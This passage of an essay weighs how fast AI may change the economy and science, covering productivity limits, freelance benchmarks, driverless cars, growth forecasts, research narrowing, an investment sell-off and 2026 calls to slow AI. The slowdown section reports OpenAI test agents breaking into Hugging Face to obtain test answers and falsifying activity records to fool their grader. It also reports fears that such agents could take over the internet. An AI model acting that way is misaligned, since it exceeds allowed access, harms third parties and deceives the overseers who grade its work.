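| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% |

Researchers who answered an accompanying survey considered generating ideas and gathering data the most important parts of their work, but they used Claude relatively little for either. Data gathering takes 28.6% of research time on average, so research would become at most 3.5 times as fast if AI made everything else instantaneous. That average covers very different subjects. Some researchers gather data by downloading files, which AI can do, while others have to grow cells.

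The study also modelled how much research output could rise. In statistics and computer science, two of the subjects best suited to AI, output would roughly double with AI's current abilities, and rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16 if AI automated every step that doesn't involve physical work. Anthropic presents these as scenarios that depend on the model's assumptions, not as forecasts. In Amdahl's formula, leaving about 6% of the work slow would limit the increase to a factor of 15 or 16.

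Researchers spend an estimated 63% of their working time on teaching, reviewing and other tasks outside research. If AI took over these tasks, they would have about 2.7 times as many hours for research, including experiments that only people can do. AI could therefore speed up laboratory science somewhat without getting better at laboratory work.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, report that 98% of the academics who answered their survey expect AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. All of them had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so they are not a neutral sample. They mostly cited faster completion of research tasks, a gain that a slow experiment can cancel out.

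### Paid work and the cost of checking

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures usefulness more directly than most benchmarks. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video production, that clients had paid people to do. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

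How much time such a system saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a company gives every project to AI first, has a person check the result, and has a professional redo the failures from scratch. If checking takes a fraction c of the time needed to do the project, and AI succeeds on a share q of projects, each one takes c + (1 − q) of the old human time. The table shows how fast the company then works, where 1 is its speed without AI:

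| Time to check a project | 2.5% success | 21% success | 41.3% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of the time to do it | 0.98 | 1.19 | 1.57 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 1.12 | 1.46 |
| 25% | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

AI saves time only when q is larger than c. With q at 2.5%, AI would have slowed the company down in every row, but at 41.3% it helps in all but the last. So a steady improvement in AI can make no difference to a business for years and then start to matter quite suddenly. The calculation can understate the time AI saves, because a professional can often repair a failed attempt instead of starting again.

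The Decoder reports that Anthropic roughly halved its estimate of AI's effect on productivity to account for how often Claude failed at tasks, which it had measured for the first time. Claude failed more often on more complex work. The data came from November 2025, when the best agents were near the bottom of the Remote Labor Index, so a productivity estimate made with current models would probably be higher.

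The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is evidence against the view that AI would stay impressive but useless. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose claim is about what happens after AI can do the work. Freelancing is a good place to test that claim, because clients can switch to AI without reorganising a company or getting a regulator's approval. If they still hire about as many people in two or three years, habit and distrust must be slowing AI down more than institutions are. If freelance work collapses within a year, AI can spread very quickly where nothing blocks it, though a hospital could still take decades to adopt it.

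### The slow road of driverless cars

Driverless cars are the clearest recent case of a capable AI system operating in the physical world. Google began its self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2009, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports more than half a million rides a week in November 2026. Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so those driverless miles equal less than an hour of the country's driving.

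A good safety record has not removed the regulatory risk either. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure, and the company then paused its freeway rides across the country. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. One kind of mistake by several cars stopped freeway rides for the whole fleet, which seldom happens with human drivers.

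This history fits *AI as Normal Technology* well, but growth has been faster recently. Waymo reported 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024, so the number rose about tenfold in two and a half years, doubling roughly every nine months. A technology growing exponentially looks negligible for most of its history. Nobody can tell yet whether the freeway pause is a brief interruption or a sign that growth will be harder in places with stricter rules.

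Some uses of AI may take less time than driverless cars. A driverless car has to be reliable from the first ride because a passenger can't check its decisions before it acts, whereas someone who uses AI to write a program can test the program before relying on it.

### Growth and jobs

None of this had clearly changed the growth of the US economy by the end of 2025. Gross domestic product (GDP, the total value of what a country produces) grew by an average of 2.4% a year over 2021–2025 (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*). Total factor productivity (output relative to both labour and capital) grew by about 1% a year. Output per hour was still rising more slowly than during the computer boom.

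AI is still a small part of the economy, which is one reason not to read too much into these figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, or 0.1% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. The benefit to customers could be several times what they pay and still be hard to see in national statistics. But the revenue is growing so fast that the statistics for 2026 and 2027 will be a better test.

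The evidence on jobs is disputed. Karger and colleagues describe research that found a 13% relative decline in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. A Danish study found a similar decline among young workers, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

Amdahl's formula also helps explain why a huge gain in one part of the economy can add little to the total. About 20% of the US labour force does business and analytical work. Suppose AI did all of it instantly, no other work became faster, and people still wanted different goods and services in the same proportions. Output could then rise by 25% (1/0.8), but only if the people who had done that work moved into other jobs. If they stayed unemployed, output would not rise at all, because the other 80% of the work would limit it. How quickly people move therefore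 matters as much for growth as what AI can do. If the whole change took ten years, it would add about 2.3 percentage points to annual growth, and if it took thirty years, only about 0.7.

### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey, which took eight hours on average, described three possible states of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and AI researchers can do years of research in months or even days.

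On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The superforecasters put the rapid scenario at 13%. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, first overall and then on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true:

| Group | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, rapid AI | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, rapid AI |
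| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

An economy growing at 2.5% a year doubles in 28 years, while one growing at 3.5% takes 20 years and one growing at 5.3% takes about 13. The US economy grew by an average of 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973, so among the experts only the AI specialists expected rapid AI to bring clearly faster growth than the postwar boom. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050 if AI advances rapidly. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and most of the rest to an ageing population.

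These forecasts fall far short of a century of progress in a decade. If total factor productivity measures technological progress, a century of growth at the present 1% a year multiplies output by about 2.7. Achieving that in ten years would take growth of more than 10% a year. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected 2.5% a year by the late 2040s, about two and a half times the present pace.

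The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. Some thought that rapid AI progress could itself hold back growth if many people stopped working or societies became unstable.

Published estimates by economists range much more widely than these medians. Karger and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's calculation that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's estimate of even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour. The economists surveyed were uncertain too, and pooling their full ranges for the late 2040s under rapid AI gives a 10% chance of growth above 8.4% a year.

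The medians warrant some caution. Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey, although the researchers weighted the economists' answers to make them more representative. The respondents also answered before most of the advances of 2026. Judging by Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon, AI had arguably passed the slow scenario's level for software by May, more than three years early. The scenarios also cover robots and creative work, where progress may be slower, but 39% for the slow scenario now looks too high.

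Correcting this would change the growth forecasts little. Even if economists were certain that AI would advance rapidly, their median forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from 2.5% to 3.3%. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different views of how very capable AI would affect it, not how soon such AI would arrive. METR researcher Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. If the survey is right, better measurements of AI capability will not settle the dispute about growth, and forecasters will learn more by watching how companies, hospitals and regulators respond to the AI they already have.

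## Could AI make the future slower?

Some responses to AI could slow change. Scientists might publish more and discover less, investors might stop paying for data centres, and governments might hold the technology back. An investment crash or a ban would slow AI, but the world could still change faster than it would have without AI. Harm to science would be more serious, because discovery could end up slower than if nobody had built the technology.

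### More papers, less progress

The best-known argument that AI could harm science comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025). The number of papers scientists publish each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed level or slowed on the measures the essay collects. Narayanan and Kapoor call this the production-progress paradox and expect AI to make it worse.

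Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several rough measures of progress. In one survey of Nobel-winning discoveries from the 1910s to the 1980s, scientists rated the later ones about as important as the earlier ones, although far more people were doing research by the 1980s. In 1970, about 90% of the work that won Nobel Prizes was less than 20 years old, and by 2015 only about 50% was. Great discoveries may have become rarer, or they may just take longer to win recognition. Another measure uses citations to identify "disruptive" papers, but it doesn't count AlphaFold, the AI system for predicting protein structures that earned a Nobel Prize in 2024. Together, these measures are good evidence that each researcher produces less progress than before. They accept that it is less clear whether total progress per year has fallen.

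This slowdown began long before modern AI, so their argument is about whether AI will make its causes worse. One possible cause is limited attention. Suppose a researcher reads 200 papers a year in a field that publishes 4,000. A new paper by an unknown author has about a 5% chance of reaching that researcher. If AI triples the field's output, the chance falls to about 1.7%, and readers may fall back on papers that are already famous. Narayanan and Kapoor compare producing more papers to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at the toll booth. AI could also help find good papers, but in their view existing search tools such as Google Scholar already make it harder for new ideas to get noticed.

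Errors could also slow science down. Narayanan and Kapoor found that mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields. A review of over 400 papers on diagnosing Covid-19 with AI found no clinically useful tools. Such errors could cancel out the gains from AI if they waste enough work. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year, of which 80 are sound. AI then triples the output to 300 papers, but only half are sound. If each flawed paper wastes as much work as a sound one saves, the field's net gain falls from 60 to zero. If a flawed paper does only half as much harm, the net gain rises slightly, from 70 to 75. Tools that find errors quickly would therefore matter a lot, and several projects already use AI to find them.

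Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that accurate predictions could keep scientists using bad theories. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets very well, because they added another small circle to the model whenever a prediction failed. The model with the Sun at the centre was far simpler, though not much more accurate. A scientist whose AI model already predicts well may have little reason to look for a simpler explanation.

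### What 41 million papers show

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026, is the largest study of these effects. Hao, Xu and colleagues took 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which ones had used AI. It identified 310,957, or 0.75%.

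Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an expected 7.3 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.7 for others. Teams that used AI were smaller, mostly because they had fewer junior members (2.0 on average instead of 2.9). This could hurt science a generation later if fewer people train on such teams, although the juniors who used AI were more likely to stay in academia.

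To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew samples of AI papers and other papers, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. When they divided the six disciplines into more than 200 subfields, AI papers covered a narrower range in over 70% of them. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which suggests that many researchers were working on the same popular problem without building on one another's results.

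The narrowing seems to come from the availability of data. Research using AI clustered in areas with plenty of data, while where scientists used AI had almost no relation to funding priorities or a topic's original impact. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, for which data are scarce, could therefore get less attention.

These results don't show that science as a whole has narrowed. The study compares AI papers with other papers, which make up more than 99% of the total. AI narrows science only if it draws people away from topics they would otherwise have studied, and this comparison can't show whether it does. Narrower science also isn't necessarily slower, since Hao and colleagues note that overlapping work can help with replication and practical solutions. The study could not fully establish cause and effect either. Scientists who used AI still did better than others with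 similar early careers, but the two groups may have differed in other ways. Most of the data also come from the decades before large language models.

The discoveries AI helped make in 2026 look quite different from routine work on popular topics. In February, physicists reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had spotted a pattern in the interactions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had studied these interactions for 40 years. cpwalker's newsletter essay *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* mentions both this finding and amateurs' use of AI to solve long-standing mathematical problems. By September, AI had also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto took this as a sign of how far ahead the leading American companies were.

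AI has also overturned accepted ideas. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, published by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams in October 2026, refuted two standard assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it. This is a counterexample to the worry that AI will make flawed theories last longer.

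However, most of these results come from mathematics and theoretical subjects, where proofs are easy to check and nobody needs a large dataset. Hao and colleagues left out mathematics and computer science, so these results don't contradict their findings. AI may be speeding up mathematics and theoretical work while filling parts of medicine with weak papers. There is reasonable evidence that AI concentrates research on fewer topics, but little evidence so far that science is slower than it would have been without AI.

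### If the money runs out

AI development depends on investors as well as researchers. In the autumn of 2026, investors doubted the returns on AI spending and worried about how companies were financing it, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026) reported that an index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

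Share prices can fall without companies cutting investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $740 billion in total in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). But falling confidence matters more when companies have to borrow. Alphabet and Meta were spending more cash than their businesses brought in, and the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports the bank's warning that this financing had become so complex and opaque that trouble in one area was more likely to spread.

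AI progress could slow even if companies didn't cut their spending at all. The world's AI chip capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If it was 1 at the end of 2025 and 3.3 at the end of 2026, companies added 2.3 during 2026. If they added another 2.3 in 2027, the total would reach 5.6, which is growth of only 1.7-fold. Here is what this could mean for AI progress, assuming that algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient every year and that a doubling of chips helps as much as a doubling of efficiency:

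| Chip capacity that companies add in 2027 | Growth of total capacity | AI progress compared with the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enough to continue the trend | 3.3-fold | 100% |
| Same as in 2026 | 1.7-fold | 71% |
| Half as much as in 2026 | 1.3-fold | 61% |
| None | 1-fold | 48% |

The lower rows are probably too optimistic, because researchers need chips for experiments and would find better algorithms more slowly without new chips. But AI companies with fewer customers could use more of their existing chips for research. A cut would also take time to have its full effect, since many data centres are already under construction. So a crash would probably slow AI considerably without stopping it.

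The dot-com crash shows that a technology can keep spreading while its investors lose money. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value between March 2000 and October 2002. Yet in Gordon's figures, US productivity grew faster from 1996 to 2004 than in the periods just before and after. Businesses were still learning to use computers and the internet, and much of the equipment from the boom remained useful. AI chips age faster than the optical fibre of the 1990s, so a long slump in AI might leave less useful equipment behind.

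The wider economy could suffer more than the technology. If many AI borrowers defaulted at the same time, lenders could lose so much that they cut credit to companies that have nothing to do with AI. The economy could then be smaller for a few years than it would have been without AI, even while the models kept improving.

### Calls for a slowdown

In 2026, some of the people building AI asked to slow down for safety, whereas investors would slow it to protect their money. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reports that in early June Anthropic called for slowing or suspending development. In late July, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the US government to help set a deliberate pace for automated AI development.

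The alarm grew because of an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased model could exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code, because they believed it held some of the test's answers. They then altered records of their activity to trick the program that graded them.

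In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face incident, could take over the entire internet.

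His plan has three steps. Each company would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

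Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could now greatly reduce the risk, though he did not propose to stop training models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. The slowdown needed depends on when models would otherwise reach those critical levels. If that is two years away at the current pace, gaining one year means moving at two-thirds of that pace, and gaining two means moving at half of it. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, half the current pace is about the pace of 2025, so AI would still be advancing quickly.

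Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all supported the proposal in some form, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Altman promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, which had already paused training of GPT-6 Astra for just over two weeks. If time horizons double every 129 days, a two-week pause leaves a company's time horizon about 7% shorter than it would have been.

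Critics suspected the companies' motives. The technology investor David Sacks said that a company worried about superintelligence could simply agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposal a cartel. *The American Conservative* argued that heavy regulation would hurt new companies most, and noted that Anthropic was paying one of its new evaluators, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race.

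Sacks's objection doesn't account for competition. A company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival that doesn't, so each has a reason to continue even if all would prefer a slower pace. An agreement could solve this, but competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow exemption, though Altman thought the safety work could begin without one.

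On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Most of the antitrust experts a business group consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators, the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026).

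President Trump rejected the slowdown. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes his promise to the United Nations to encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". On 29 September he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. China was hostile too. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, as calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

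Some members of Congress wanted to go much further than Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison and that courts could dissolve companies that did so. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna planned a narrower bill to ban models that improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The bill would also place independent auditors inside every leading AI company.

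In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave the bill little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats' victory in the November midterms makes some kind of law more likely, but Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Amodei's position also became more specific in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

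These calls had not visibly slowed Anthropic by the end of October. ETV Bharat notes that Amodei published his first essay while METR was collecting the data that showed the company's progress speeding up. This shows how little a public commitment can change on its own, but it doesn't prove that Amodei was insincere. Outside evaluators slow development only if someone acts on their findings, and the steps that would slow it depend on other companies and governments.

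A slowdown now might also prevent a longer one later. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Italian voters turned against nuclear power and the country closed all its reactors. A serious AI accident could similarly lead to bans much broader than anything Amodei proposes. If a year of caution made such an accident less likely, it could bring the benefits of AI sooner on average, though nobody has good estimates of the probabilities involved.

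### When a forecast changes the outcome

Amodei hopes his warning about the internet will turn out wrong because people act on it. People can also make a forecast come true by acting on it, which the sociologist Robert Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will fail and rush to withdraw their money.

Moore's law was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s the chip industry published roadmaps that set out which technologies it would need, and by when, to keep doubling the number of transistors every two years. A new generation of chips requires new machines, materials and design software at the same time, so a supplier that finishes early has nobody to sell to. With the roadmaps, hundreds of companies could work to the same timetable. Chip makers also had to assume that their rivals would keep to it, so they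 had a strong reason not to fall behind.

The industry could use the timetable to coordinate this work, but the work was still difficult. It abandoned the old roadmap in 2016 as further shrinking became harder and more expensive. Nobody can know how fast chips would have improved if Moore had not published his prediction.

Expectations about AI attract money in a similar way. Investors who expect rapid progress pay for chips, which help produce that progress. Karpf notes that Anthropic described a possible market of $30 trillion while it was preparing to sell shares. If investors came to expect a plateau, they could help cause one by withholding money.

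These effects might seem to make accurate public forecasts impossible, since publishing a forecast changes the thing it is about. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that this is not always true. Suppose a forecaster predicts that AI capability will double x times next year, and that people's reactions then lead to f(x) doublings. The forecast is correct if

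f(x) = x

The forecaster therefore has to find a number that remains right after people have reacted to it. The table gives three invented reactions:

| Doublings forecast | Result if warnings bring gradual restraint | Result if optimism brings investment | Result if any forecast above 5 triggers a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 |
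| 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

In the column for gradual restraint, f(x) = 6 − x/2. Someone who ignores the reaction and predicts 6 doublings will see only 3, but someone who predicts 4 will be right. In the column for investment, forecasts of 2 and 5 both come true, as would a forecast of about 3.5 if the results change steadily between the rows. The forecaster therefore influences the outcome by choosing which of these forecasts to publish. In the last column, no forecast comes true, because a forecast of 5 or less leads to 6 doublings, while a forecast of 6 leads to a ban and only 1 doubling.

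Grunberg and Modigliani's proof requires that the possible outcomes have a lower and an upper limit, and that a slight change in the forecast never cause a sudden jump in the outcome. At the lowest possible forecast, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at the highest, it can't be higher. If the outcome changes smoothly in between, some forecast must match its outcome. The outcome in the last column drops suddenly from 6 to 1, which breaks the second condition. Laws that ban a technology once it crosses a threshold could have the same effect. If nobody knows exactly how alarming a forecast must be to trigger a ban, the chance of a ban rises gradually as forecasts become more alarming, and a forecaster can again be right on average. In any single year, though, the result will be close to either 6 or 1.

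The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will react to it. For AI, even the direction of the reaction is uncertain, and a warning meant to slow AI could speed it up. Amodei's claim that AI has started to speed up its own development may persuade legislators to restrain AI and investors to buy Anthropic's shares. According to The Indian Express, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, made a similar point when he accused AI companies of emphasising security problems because they planned to sell security products.

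This also makes old forecasts harder to grade. If someone predicts that AI will automate its own research in 2027 and it doesn't, the technology may have been less capable than expected, or Congress may have believed the forecast and passed a law to slow the work. Readers can't tell which happened unless the forecaster recorded, along with the date, which laws and how much investment the forecaster assumed.
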